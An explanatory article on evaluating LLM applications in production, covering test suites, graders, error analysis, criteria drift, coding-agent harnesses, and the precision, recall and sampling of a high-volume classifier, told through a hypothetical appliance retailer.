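# How teams evaluate LLM applications in production, and how this differs from evaluating AI coding agents

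## What exactly is being evaluated?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on huge amounts of text so that it can continue, answer or transform the text it receives. An LLM application is any product or internal system that uses one or more calls to a model for part of its work, such as labeling messages, extracting figures from invoices, answering customers or searching documents. A coding agent is a model that uses tools to read, edit and run code over many steps to complete a software task. Both kinds of system make mistakes that vary from one run to the next, so teams evaluate them before and after release to find out how well they work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the simplest form of evaluation as giving the system an input and applying grading logic to its output.

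### The system and the model

Most people know evaluation from public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare general-purpose models. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of a course for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, separates these model benchmarks from product evals. A product eval covers everything the user's result depends on: the model, the prompt (the application's instructions to the model), the documents or records the software retrieves, the tools the model can call, and the surrounding code. The guide's example is an agent that cancels orders. Its team has to check whether the agent picked the right order and whether it waited for the cancellation to succeed before confirming it to the customer. The team can learn little about either from a high score on graduate-level science questions, because that benchmark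 has no connection to the company's order system.

Practitioners seem to agree. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build LLM products. Some teams consulted public leaderboards to narrow their choice of model, but none ran a broad benchmark suite such as MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects, to evaluate the product itself. One interviewee called such suites "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common this view is, but a comparison of model performance points in the same direction. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on German-language tasks from public administration. The top performers differed between tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions, and a model's size alone was a poor predictor of its quality. A public ranking can therefore help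 a team draw up a shortlist, but a high rank does not settle which model suits the team's own task. *MÖVE* also compared models without the prompt, retrieval and tools that a real product adds.

A score for the whole system helps a team decide whether to release it, but is much less help in working out what to fix. Several of the teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had plenty of results but could not act on them, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model.

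### Three systems at one company

Imagine a large online retailer of household appliances that runs three such systems.

The urgency classifier labels each of the million messages the company receives every day as urgent or not urgent. A report of a smoking dryer, for example, should go to the top of the queue. Each run has one step, a single model call. Support staff notice a false alarm within minutes, when they open the message and find a question about delivery times. A missed emergency stays in the ordinary queue. Sometimes the company never learns of it, and otherwise it finds out days later, when the customer or their lawyer follows up.

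The support assistant handles about 20,000 conversations a day. It receives a customer's message and the conversation so far, then writes a reply and sometimes issues a refund. A typical run takes five to ten steps: confirm who the customer is, look up the order, retrieve the relevant passage of the refund policy, call the refund tool, and write the answer. That length is realistic, since *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 68% of the deployed agents it surveyed ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The customer sees a mistake at once but may not recognise it, and will believe a wrong return deadline. A customer who is refunded 200 dollars too much has little reason to complain, so the accounts department finds that error when it reconciles the month's payments.

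The coding agent works in the company's repository, which stores its source code and every past change to it. The agent's input is the repository and an issue, a written description of a bug or missing feature. Its output is a patch, a proposed code change that an engineer reviews as a pull request. It handles about 30 issues a day. To turn an issue into a patch, it searches files, edits them, runs tests and reads error messages. On CursorBench, a set of tasks that the coding-tool company Cursor takes from its users' real sessions, the average run had between 21 and 295 steps, depending on the model and how much reasoning it was set to do. The company's automated tests expose crude mistakes within minutes, and the reviewing engineer may catch subtler ones within a day. Mistakes that get past both can stay in the product for months before a customer runs into them.

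### What a test consists of

Suppose the team behind the support assistant has rewritten the prompt and wants to know whether refunds still work. They write a **test case**, which is one input together with the criteria for judging the result. (A test case for an agent is usually called a *task*.) The input is a message from a customer who wants a refund for a new kettle that leaks, plus a copy of the order database showing that this customer bought one kettle for $40. The criteria are that the database afterwards holds exactly one refund for that order, of $40, and that the reply makes clear when the money will arrive.

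A **trial** is one attempt by the assistant at this case. Because a model's output varies, a single trial is weak evidence, so the team might run five and find that four succeed. Every trial produces a **trace**, the full record of the run, with the customer's message, the order lookup, the policy passage, the call to the refund tool and the final reply. Anthropic's engineers distinguish the trace from the outcome, which is the state of things when the run is over. A trace can end with a reply promising a refund when the database contains none, and a team that looked only at the reply would count that trial as a success.

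The **grader** is whatever assigns the score, and it can be code, a model or a person. Code is the obvious choice for checking the refund itself, because a few lines can query the database, and running them costs almost nothing and gives the same verdict every time. But code rejects correct results in a form its author did not foresee. Anthropic's guide mentions a benchmark whose grader penalised the answer 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. To grade the clarity of the reply, the team can use an LLM judge, which is a language model used as a grader. A judge can accept the many different wordings of a good answer, but its verdicts are not fully repeatable, and the team has to compare them with human verdicts before relying on them. The team checks all other grading against the judgement of a person who knows the refund policy, but human grading is slow and expensive.

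Companies still rely heavily on human review, even though it is expensive. Pan and colleagues had 31 respondents report how they evaluate their deployed agents, allowing more than one answer: 74% named human review, 52% LLM judges and 42% rules in code. The sample is small and came largely through the researchers' own networks and events, so the order of the three methods is more informative than the exact percentages.

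An **evaluation suite** is a maintained collection of test cases and the code that runs and grades them. The suite for the urgency classifier might consist of 2,000 old messages, each labeled by experienced support staff, and a script that runs the classifier on them and compares its labels with the staff's. It has to be maintained because customers' messages change. If the retailer starts selling electric bicycles, for example, the team has to add messages about overheating batteries, or the score will gradually stop reflecting how well the classifier handles the messages that arrive.

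### The harness around the model

The coding agent is especially easy to confuse with its model. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, define a coding agent as a language model inside a harness. The **agent harness** is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context (the text the model currently has in view) and runs its loop of action and response. At the retailer, the harness determines whether the agent can search the repository by keyword, how much of a long test log it sees, and when a run that is making no progress ends. If an engineer changes any of this, the company has a different coding agent, even though the model is the same.

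Researchers disagree about how much the harness changes a model's results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of the tasks in the public benchmark SWE-bench Pro under a standard harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran the same model on the same 169 tasks but changed how the harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work. The number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. However, Lewis had limited the model's context to 20,480 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and with so little context, the handling of old material is bound to matter a great deal.

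Liu and Han also reran the same model in the same harness with nothing changed, a control that most such comparisons lack. Across seven models and three widely used harnesses, no harness led consistently. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the result of 13% of the tasks at the median, and so did a plain rerun. Some pairings of model and harness still stood out. The OpenCode harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model but led one of them by 14 points with another model on a different set of tasks. Token use varies more than the pass rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) measured differences of up to 40-fold in tokens per solved task, against 0 to 8 points in the share of tasks solved. These results give little support to the idea that one harness is simply better, but they are a good reason to test the exact pair of model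 and harness that the company means to run and to measure its token use.

Public benchmarks have a larger role for coding agents than for the retailer's other two systems. The hamel.dev guide recommends starting with them when an agent handles a wide variety of software tasks, and using product-specific tests when its work is narrow. But public benchmarks can become inadequate even for a very general coding product. According to Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*, Cursor's engineers built CursorBench after noticing that public scores no longer matched how developers received new models. One of its tasks is a pasted error report with the single word "fix".

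### Before and after release

Running a suite of stored cases is a form of **offline evaluation**, which involves no real users. **Online evaluation** measures the released system on live traffic. The support assistant's team runs the refund cases offline each time somebody changes the prompt. Once the new prompt is live, the team can have an LLM judge grade a sample of the previous day's conversations. It can also run an A/B test, giving half the customers the new version and half the old, and compare how many in each group have to write again within a week. Coding tools can be evaluated online too. According to hamel.dev, GitHub's Copilot team tracked whether users accepted Copilot's suggestions and kept the code.

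Live traffic contains problems that nobody thought to write a test for, but it usually doesn't come with correct answers. The kettle case includes the correct refund, whereas for yesterday's conversations somebody still has to work out what the right reply would have been. By then, any wrong reply has already reached the customer.

Figures on how many teams use offline or online evaluation are hard to reconcile. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by a company that sells evaluation tools, 52.4% of organisations reported offline evaluation on test sets and 37.3% reported online evaluation. Pan and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 teams they studied in depth had no benchmark set and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Part of the gap may come from definitions. Pan and colleagues counted only curated sets of tasks with expected outputs, while survey respondents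 could well have counted a looser collection of examples as a "test set".

### Where the three systems differ

The retailer's three teams share this vocabulary but face different problems, starting with how to check success. Pan and colleagues describe coding agents as a rare case in which developers can check the output quickly by compiling and testing it. Public benchmarks go further and use tests that the agent cannot see. At the other extreme, Pan and colleagues found an AI agent used in insurance whose developers learned of errors only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. The support assistant falls in between, since a database query can confirm whether the refund went through but there is no comparable check on the quality of the explanation. The urgency classifier produces the simplest output of the three, but its team can't count errors until people decide what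 "urgent" means.

The length of a run affects how much testing a team can afford. Labelling one message takes one short model call. On CursorBench, the average cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $48. At the top price, running a hundred tasks once would cost about $4,800, and each repeat would cost that much again.

Volume makes the urgency classifier harder to check than the coding agent. If the classifier is wrong about one message in a thousand, it produces 1,000 wrong labels a day, far too many to find by reading, while an engineer can look at each of the coding agent's 30 pull requests. The harm from an error also varies, both between systems and within each one. A bad patch wastes an hour of work if the reviewer rejects it, but can break the checkout page for every customer if the reviewer approves it. A needless refund on a kettle costs 40 dollars. A false alarm from the classifier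 wastes a minute of somebody's time, but a missed message about a smoking dryer may result in a house burning down.

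## How do teams decide what to test?

The retailer's support assistant can fail a customer in more ways than anyone could list in advance, and its team has time to write a few hundred test cases at most. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend choosing cases through error analysis, which means reading what the system has already done and writing tests for the failures that turn up. A team could instead name the qualities of a good reply, such as accuracy and politeness, and write some cases for each, but Husain and Shankar consider generic measures of this kind counterproductive.

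### Error analysis on 100 conversations

Teams start with about 100 traces that cover different kinds of customers and requests. Someone who knows the subject reads them and describes whatever went wrong in their own words, which qualitative researchers call open coding. At the retailer, this would be an experienced member of the support staff rather than an engineer. At first the reader should note only the first failure in each trace, because one mistake often causes the next. For example, if the assistant looks up the wrong order, it then issues the wrong refund. The hamel.dev guide adds that the reader should leave the cause for later and record every problem the customer had, even one the model could not have prevented.

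The reader then sorts the notes into groups of similar failures (axial coding), counts each group, and keeps reading traces until they stop revealing new kinds of failure or changing the existing ones. In the current version of the method, once the reader has annotated 30 traces alone, an AI agent searches the rest for likely instances of the same failures, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion. The reader starts alone because the agent's early guesses could bias them, and they might then miss problems that only someone familiar with the product would notice.

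Suppose the assistant's team takes 100 random conversations from last week and finds a problem in 38 of them. With imaginary numbers, the result might look like this:

| What went wrong | Conversations | What the team does next |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong return deadline | 11 | Corrects the prompt and writes test cases |
| Second question in a message ignored | 9 | Adds an instruction to the prompt, then reads more conversations |
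| No tracking link for a shipped order | 8 | Asks the engineers to build a tracking tool |
| No handover when the customer asks for a person | 5 | Writes test cases |
| Refund promised but never issued | 3 | Writes test cases with a database check |
| Refund of the wrong amount | 2 | Writes test cases with a database check |

Wrong refunds are worth testing for even though they are the least common problem, because each one costs money and the accounts department doesn't notice until the end of the month. Two in the 100 conversations reviewed suggests 400 among the day's 20,000, although with so few instances the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 1,400. Even 50 a day would justify writing a few lines of code to compare each refund with its order.

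Some frequent failures don't need a test, at least for now. For example, an assistant may be unable to send a tracking link because it has no tool for finding one, or it may ignore a user's second question because the prompt never told it to answer everything. The hamel.dev guide recommends fixing such gaps first and building automated graders for the failures that persist. It also recommends considering the effort a grader takes, since an LLM judge needs at least 100 labeled examples and weekly upkeep.

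The wrong deadlines do deserve test cases. The team copies the customer's message and the order data from several of the 11 conversations and writes the correct deadline beside each. It can then add variations, such as an opened kettle or a refrigerator bought in a sale, to test whether the corrected prompt works in other conversations too.

These counts estimate how common each failure is only because the team sampled at random. Husain and Shankar now suggest having the agent pick a varied initial sample, which should expose unusual problems sooner, but counts from such a sample can't be used to estimate failure rates. Random sampling can also miss rare failures. A failure that affects one conversation in 200 reaches 100 customers a day, yet a random sample of 100 conversations would miss it about 60% of the time. To balance the two approaches, the guide recommends searching deliberately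 for suspicious traces while keeping some random ones in every batch.

### Where the cases come from

Once a system is live, its logs are the obvious source of test cases. Teams can narrow the search to unusually long conversations or repeated attempts at the same step, though an odd-looking trace may turn out to be fine.

Complaints are a more direct way to find failures. Anthropic's engineers advise teams with a released product to turn user reports from the bug tracker and support queue into test cases. They also warn that feedback is sparse, leans towards severe problems and rarely includes an explanation. Of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 17 collected user feedback, but several doubted the value of a thumbs up or down. One who worked on legal research said that an answer can go wrong in several specific ways and a thumbs-down doesn't show which. Users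 and developers also disagree about what counts as a failure. Another interviewee described test sessions in which the technical staff saw a bug but the user was delighted. Some failures never produce a complaint, such as when a customer receives 200 dollars too much.

Experts can supply cases that have not yet appeared in the logs. Someone with ten years on the retailer's phone lines may know that people with a dangerous dryer often write that it "smells a bit funny", and the urgency classifier's test suite should include such a message. Fifteen of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed worked with experts on an ongoing basis, for example by having lawyers check legal accuracy. Anthropic's engineers suggest that teams start by writing down the checks they already perform by hand before each release.

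Before release there are no logs, so teams often have a model invent the inputs. If they just ask it for test questions, they tend to get generic and repetitive ones. The hamel.dev guide proposes choosing a few dimensions along which real requests vary. For the support assistant, these might be the type of request, the customer's mood and any earlier contact. The team writes 20 combinations by hand, such as "refund, angry, third message", and has a model produce more. In a separate step, the model turns each combination into a customer's message. Synthetic cases also help teams test for a known failure that rarely appears in the logs, such as the wrong refund amounts. But they can't show how often a failure happens, and models tend to miss the quirks of specialised material such as medical records and legal filings.

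### The first suite

Anthropic's engineers recommend starting with 20 to 50 simple test cases drawn from real failures. They see teams put off testing in the belief that it requires hundreds. They reason that early in development, a change to the prompt often has an effect large enough to detect with a small sample. A mature product improves in smaller steps, so teams need more cases, or harder ones, to detect them.

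Each case has to be clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a result. A criterion such as "the database holds one refund of $40" meets this standard, unlike "the assistant handles the refund well." Anthropic's engineers also advise writing a reference solution, a known correct result that passes every grader, to prove that the task is possible. If a strong model fails a task in every one of many trials, they first suspect a problem with the task.

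A suite also needs cases in which a behaviour should not occur. If the team responds to the five missed handovers by writing five cases in which the customer asks for a person, an assistant that hands over every conversation would pass them all. Anthropic had the same problem when it built web search for its Claude chat product. The model had to search when someone asked about the weather but answer from memory when someone asked who founded Apple. The team wrote cases for both kinds of question, and still needed many rounds of changes to the prompt and the tests to find a good balance. Similarly, the urgency classifier's suite should include both the smoking dryer and a non-urgent message with similar wording, such as a customer asking whether a toaster comes in smoke grey.

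### How a suite ages

Anthropic separates capability tests from regression tests. Capability tests measure what a system can do and should start with a low pass rate, so that there is room to improve. Regression tests check that the system can still do what it did before, and nearly all of them should pass. A capability test can become a regression test as the system improves. Suppose a customer returns one of three discounted items, and the assistant at first gets the refund right in only three of ten trials. Once it succeeds almost every time, the team moves the case to the regression suite, where a later failure suggests that a change has broken refunds.

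A capability suite is saturated when the system passes every solvable task, so the score can't rise even if the next model is much better. SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real software issues, was close to saturation when Anthropic's engineers wrote their guide, after scores had climbed from about 40% to over 80% in a year. Scores can mislead well before saturation, because only the hardest tasks are left and a large improvement adds just a few points. A suite can also miss improvements because its tasks are too simple to show them. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's tests asked for code in a single attempt, while the new model's gains were on longer and more complex tasks.

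Opinions differ on what to do with tests that always pass. Anthropic's engineers keep running them continuously to catch regressions. The hamel.dev guide advises running them less often or retiring them, starting with those that use an LLM judge. The choice depends largely on cost. A database check on refunds is worth keeping for years even if it never fails, because it costs almost nothing to run. An LLM judge that has approved the tone of every reply for six months is expensive to run and provides little new information.

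Teams have to add new failures to the test suite as they remove old ones. The guide reports that teams typically review at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks, and it suggests reviewing 10 to 20 a week in between, with extra reviews after incidents. Because the suite changes, its scores aren't comparable over time. If the assistant's pass rate drops from 92% to 85% in the month when the team adds 40 hard cases, the assistant may not have got worse. The guide therefore suggests tracking long-term trends with business measures, such as the share of customers who leave.

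### Criteria that change during grading

Experts often work out what they want from an application while they are reading its traces. The hamel.dev guide gives the example of a support agent that passes refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. A reviewer might realise how frustrating this process is for the customer only after reading a few of these conversations.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) uses the term **criteria drift** for the way people's criteria change as they grade outputs. In the study, nine practitioners had up to 40 minutes to build automated checks for GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers when it was asked to pick out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, first failed any answer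 that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to find their criteria. One admitted to failing outputs that seemed fine in order to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants' criteria would have settled with more time, because they were adapting their standards to the outputs they saw, and new outputs would keep arriving. The study is thin evidence, though, since it covered nine people in one short session with a 2023 model. Adapting standards this way is also risky, because somebody who has read 50 replies without a refund date may stop minding that the date is missing. A team that relaxes a criterion ought to have a reason other than how often the system fails it.

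Later studies have found much the same pattern. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people with experience of LLM graders score items such as essays and résumés, and the criteria again emerged gradually as they read. Some of the same researchers worked on the earlier study, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study by other researchers, found that experts made their criteria more descriptive while comparing a chatbot's answers with an LLM judge's ratings.

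In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that it would come back. The two sets of overall ratings agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 where 1 would be perfect. Ratings of how clear the idea was were even less stable, at 0.28 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant, so this looks more like inconsistency than the shared change of standards that the title suggests. Inconsistency still matters to anyone who tunes a system to one round of grades. When Zhang and colleagues did so, the apparent improvement vanished once they corrected for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. The retailer's graders should be more consistent,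 because refund emails are easier to judge than research ideas. Their team can check by mixing a few old conversations into each new round of grading. When a criterion changes, somebody also has to regrade the earlier cases, or the suite will contain labels that follow two standards.

### What teams do in practice

Most teams work less formally than this advice suggests. The most detailed evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who gathered it between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in production and 6 with one in a pilot with real users. They also received 306 valid responses to an online survey and based their main results on the 86 about systems in production or pilot use.

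The study's percentages come from small samples. The 75% of teams without a benchmark set are 15 of the 20 teams interviewed. Of the other five, one built its set from scratch with expert labels, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs, support tickets and test cases. The 74% for human checks and the 52% for LLM judges are 23 and 16 of the 31 people who answered that survey question. Even if those 31 people were a random sample, the true share for human checks could be anywhere between about 57% and 86%.

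Pan and colleagues recruited participants through their own networks and events, so the sample was not random. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and the researchers say the results describe the leading edge of practice rather than the whole field.

The study's abstract says that these agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% shows how many use human checks, not how many depend on them most. It also includes checks by operators and end users during normal work, such as engineers deciding whether to carry out a repair that an agent has suggested, which are as much a safeguard as an evaluation. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review, in some cases by sending low-confidence answers to an expert and spot-checking the rest.

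Other surveys give a similar picture. In LangChain's survey from late 2025, 59.8% of the organisations that ran evaluations used human review and 53.3% used LLM judges. Among respondents with agents in production, 22.8% did no evaluation. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) surveyed 1,048 people, many of them experienced software engineers who are fairly new to AI. Their most common method was still the informal "vibe review", in which someone looks over some outputs and judges them by feel. Evaluation was also the problem they named most often in their technical setup, although the written version, Amplify Partners' *the 2026 ai engineering report* (2026), puts security, orchestration and running models within a few points of it. None of these samples represents the industry, but together they suggest that informal review is not limited to a few backward teams.

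### Formal suites or expert review?

Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark set because they worked in regulated fields with no public data, where collecting and labeling examples took months. Another team built a separate version of its agent for each client, with the client's own tools and local language, so a shared test suite would not have fit any of them. These teams used client feedback and A/B tests instead. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a necessary adaptation to systems whose output nobody can fully specify. Such checks are sometimes systematic. One interviewee, who was building a creative writing assistant, ran the same prompt for different characters, read the lines aloud and entered scores out of ten in a huge spreadsheet.

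An application can also pass its test suite and still fail users, because the suite covers only what somebody thought to include. Of the 157 enterprises in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), half had released an agent that passed their internal evaluations and then failed a customer. A single failure is enough to put a company in that half, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents that pass go on to fail.

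Anthropic's engineers accept that a team can get surprisingly far on manual testing and intuition, but in their experience trouble starts once the product has many users and somebody reports that it feels worse. Without a test suite, the team can't tell a real decline from chance, and each fix may break something else unnoticed. They also say a team with a suite can adopt a new model in days, while competitors without one spend weeks on testing. Anthropic sells new models, so it benefits from quick upgrades, but its point about unnoticed damage still holds. An expert who reads 50 conversations after every change will probably catch a general loss of quality, but is unlikely to notice that refunds on discounted orders have stopped working, because the 50 may not include one. A live experiment might eventually reveal the fault, but only after it had harmed customers or the company.

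For the support assistant, a small test suite for refunds is easy to justify, while expert readers can keep judging the tone and clarity of replies for longer. There is more disagreement about when to write the suite. Anthropic's engineers recommend writing tests before the feature exists, partly because two engineers can interpret the same specification differently. The hamel.dev guide generally advises against this, arguing that nobody can predict how a language model will fail, but makes an exception for firm rules such as never mentioning a competitor. Anthropic took the second approach with its own coding agent, Claude Code. Its developers first worked from feedback from employees and outside users, then added tests for narrow behaviors such as concise answers and file edits, and only later for harder ones such as writing more code than a task needs.

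## How is a model that classifies millions of items evaluated?

The retailer's urgency classifier answers either "urgent" or "not urgent", so its team can grade it by comparing each answer with the correct one. But only about 1% of the million messages a day are urgent, so a classifier can be right 98% of the time even if most of the messages it flags as urgent are not.

### Counting the errors

A **confusion matrix** counts how often each correct label occurs together with each predicted label. Suppose the classifier flags 95% of the urgent messages and leaves 98% of the others alone. Its matrix for one day is:

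| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Not urgent | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

The 95% is the classifier's **recall**, or true positive rate, which is the share of urgent messages it flags. The 98% is its **true negative rate**, the share of non-urgent messages it leaves unflagged, and the other 2% is its false positive rate. **Precision** is the share of flagged messages that are urgent, here 9,500 out of 29,300, or 32%. About two in three flagged messages are false alarms because 2% of the 990,000 non-urgent messages is about twice as many as 95% of the 10,000 urgent ones.

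The model's accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 98%. A program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, even though it would miss every smoking dryer.

Precision also depends on how common urgent messages are in the test. If half the messages in the team's suite are urgent, which is a sensible way to include enough of them, the same classifier has a precision of 98%. The team has to recalculate precision using the share of urgent messages in production. Reducing false positives would raise production precision most. Perfect recall would raise it only to 34%, but a true negative rate of 99.9% would raise it to 91%. Low precision also occurs in real products. *UNIVID* (2026) describes a video moderation system that raised precision from 35.9% to 75.6% in a simulated evaluation.

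### Why recall is hard to measure

To measure precision, the team draws 1,000 flagged messages and has support staff check whether each one is urgent. To measure recall, the team also has to find urgent messages that the classifier missed. A random sample of 1,000 messages contains only about 10 urgent ones. A classifier with 80% recall would flag all 10 about one time in nine, so a perfect result on this sample doesn't show that recall is close to 100%.

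The team could sample only unflagged messages, but 2,000 of them would include about one of the day's 500 misses. Each miss in the sample stands for 485 in the full day. The team would estimate recall at 100% if it found no misses, 95% if it found one, and 87% if it found three. The same classifier could easily produce any of these estimates.

In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited the social network Bluesky. Its moderation service, which combines image classifiers, fixed rules and human moderators, publishes the labels it attaches to posts. Two of the researchers judged 1,000 labeled posts and 1,000 random ones, and a third settled disagreements. They considered 83.7% of the labeled posts harmful. They also found 27 harmful posts in the random sample. The service had labeled 6 of those, so they reported a recall of 22%.

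With only 27 harmful posts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. The audit is good evidence that the service misses most of what these researchers consider harmful, but it doesn't show exactly how much. All 6 posts the service caught had automated labels, which are mainly intended for sexual and graphic images. It caught none of the 17 harmful posts in categories such as rudeness and threats, which it leaves largely to moderators, who usually see only posts that somebody has reported.

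### Sampling where the misses are likely

**Stratified sampling** makes better use of the same number of labels. The team divides the messages into groups, or strata, samples each group at its own rate, and weights each label by the number of messages it represents.

Suppose the classifier gives each message an urgency score, and the 20,000 unflagged messages that scored just below the cutoff contain 480 of the 500 misses. The team labels 1,000 messages from this group and 1,000 from the other 950,700 unflagged messages. In the first group it finds about 24 urgent messages, each of which represents 20, so it estimates 480 misses. In the second it probably finds none. The estimated recall is about 95%, and on most days it would fall between 93% and 97%. This weighting is essential, because if the team treated its 2,000 labels as a plain random sample, it would estimate over 11,000 misses in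 the day's messages and a recall of 45%.

Weighting also changes the Bluesky result. Singh and colleagues sampled about 111 posts for each of nine harm labels, although 7.4 million posts had the "porn" label and only about 10,000 had the "self-harm" label. Precision was 100% for "porn" and 51% for "rude". Overall precision is 84% if the labels count equally, but weighting each label by its number of posts gives roughly 95%, which estimates the share of all flagged posts that were labeled correctly.

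Stratified sampling works well only if the scores indicate roughly where the misses are. Suppose 200 of the 500 misses are like the messages from customers who write that their dryer "smells a bit funny", and score close to zero. They would be scattered among the 950,700 messages in the second group. Four times out of five, the team's 1,000 labels from that group would include none of them, and the team would estimate 300 misses. The rest of the time, the labels would usually include just one, which would raise the estimate to about 1,250. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a poor classifier makes stratified sampling less efficient but does not bias it, because people assign the final labels. The estimates would therefore be right on average, but a team that makes only one could still be far off.

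In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combined strata with extra sampling of likely errors and tested the method on six datasets. On images of handwritten digits, with 100 labels, the squared error of their estimate was about nine times smaller than with random sampling. On credit data with 500 labels, it was only 1.4 times smaller. On a small breast cancer dataset, extra sampling of likely errors without strata did slightly worse than random sampling, because the scores predicted the errors poorly.

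The image-sharing platform Pinterest has used weighted sampling daily for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses it to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. The system favours items with many views and a high risk score. An LLM labels the sample, typically 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area. The system then divides each item's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection. With the same number of labels, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

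Favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to the fourth power, which made violations 20% of the sample. But the margin of uncertainty was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few low-risk items with very large weights dominated the result.

Errors by the LLM labeler matter too. If 0.1% of views go to violations and the LLM wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest, about half the violations it reports are false. A team that knows both error rates can correct for this:

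true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the retailer, this gives (2.93% − 2%) / (95% − 2%) = 1%. Dobi and colleagues warn that the correction needs a precise false positive rate, which takes many labels on harmless items to measure when violations are rare.

### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold for the urgency score catches more emergencies but raises more false alarms. To choose one, the team has to put a price on both errors. Suppose a false alarm costs $0.50 of staff time and a missed emergency costs $100 on average. Three possible thresholds might compare as follows:

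| Threshold | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Precision | Daily cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,500 | 4,950 | 63% | $152,475 |
| Current | 500 | 19,800 | 32% | $59,900 |
| Low | 200 | 49,500 | 17% | $44,750 |

The low threshold is the cheapest, even though five in six of its alarms are false. Flagging a message lowers the expected cost if the message's chance of being urgent is higher than the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed urgent message. Here that is 0.50 / 100.50, or about 0.5%.

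The $100 cost of a miss is a guess, since it averages many harmless delays with an occasional house fire. If a miss costs less than about $50, the current threshold is cheaper than the low one. The calculation also assumes that staff can keep up with the 59,300 messages a day that the low threshold would flag. If they can't, a real emergency might wait behind dozens of questions about delivery times.

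A classifier can miss harmful items because its thresholds are too high or because its rules ignore some categories. To find out why Bluesky's automated labels missed harmful images, Singh and colleagues collected 336 unlabeled posts that resembled labeled ones and ran them through a close copy of the service's image checks. They found 36 harmful posts that both the service and the copy had missed. In 22 of these, an image score came fairly close to a threshold, and some thresholds were as high as 0.98. The other 14 scored high only in categories that the service's rules ignored, so lower thresholds would not have caught them.

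A prompted LLM that answers only "urgent" or "not urgent" has no threshold to adjust, but changing the prompt's wording has a similar effect. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine et al., 2026) compared models with a single non-expert reviewer on adult content that specialists had labeled. With a prompt tuned to avoid false positives, GPT-5's recall was 10.3 percentage points below the reviewer's and its false positive rate was 0.5 points lower. With a more balanced prompt, its recall was 13.5 points above the reviewer's, but its false positive rate was 16.5 points higher. Precision fell by only 8.2 points because the test set had a balanced mix of violations and harmless items. On the retailer's messages, a false positive rate 16.5 points higher would mean about 163,000 extra false alarms a day.

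### How reliable are confidence scores?

To set a threshold more finely, the team needs a score from the LLM. The team can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or use the probability the model assigned to the token "urgent". The score is **calibrated** if it matches how often the model is right, so that 90% of answers scored 90% are correct. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the choice of measurement can change which of the two looks better, even for the same answers.

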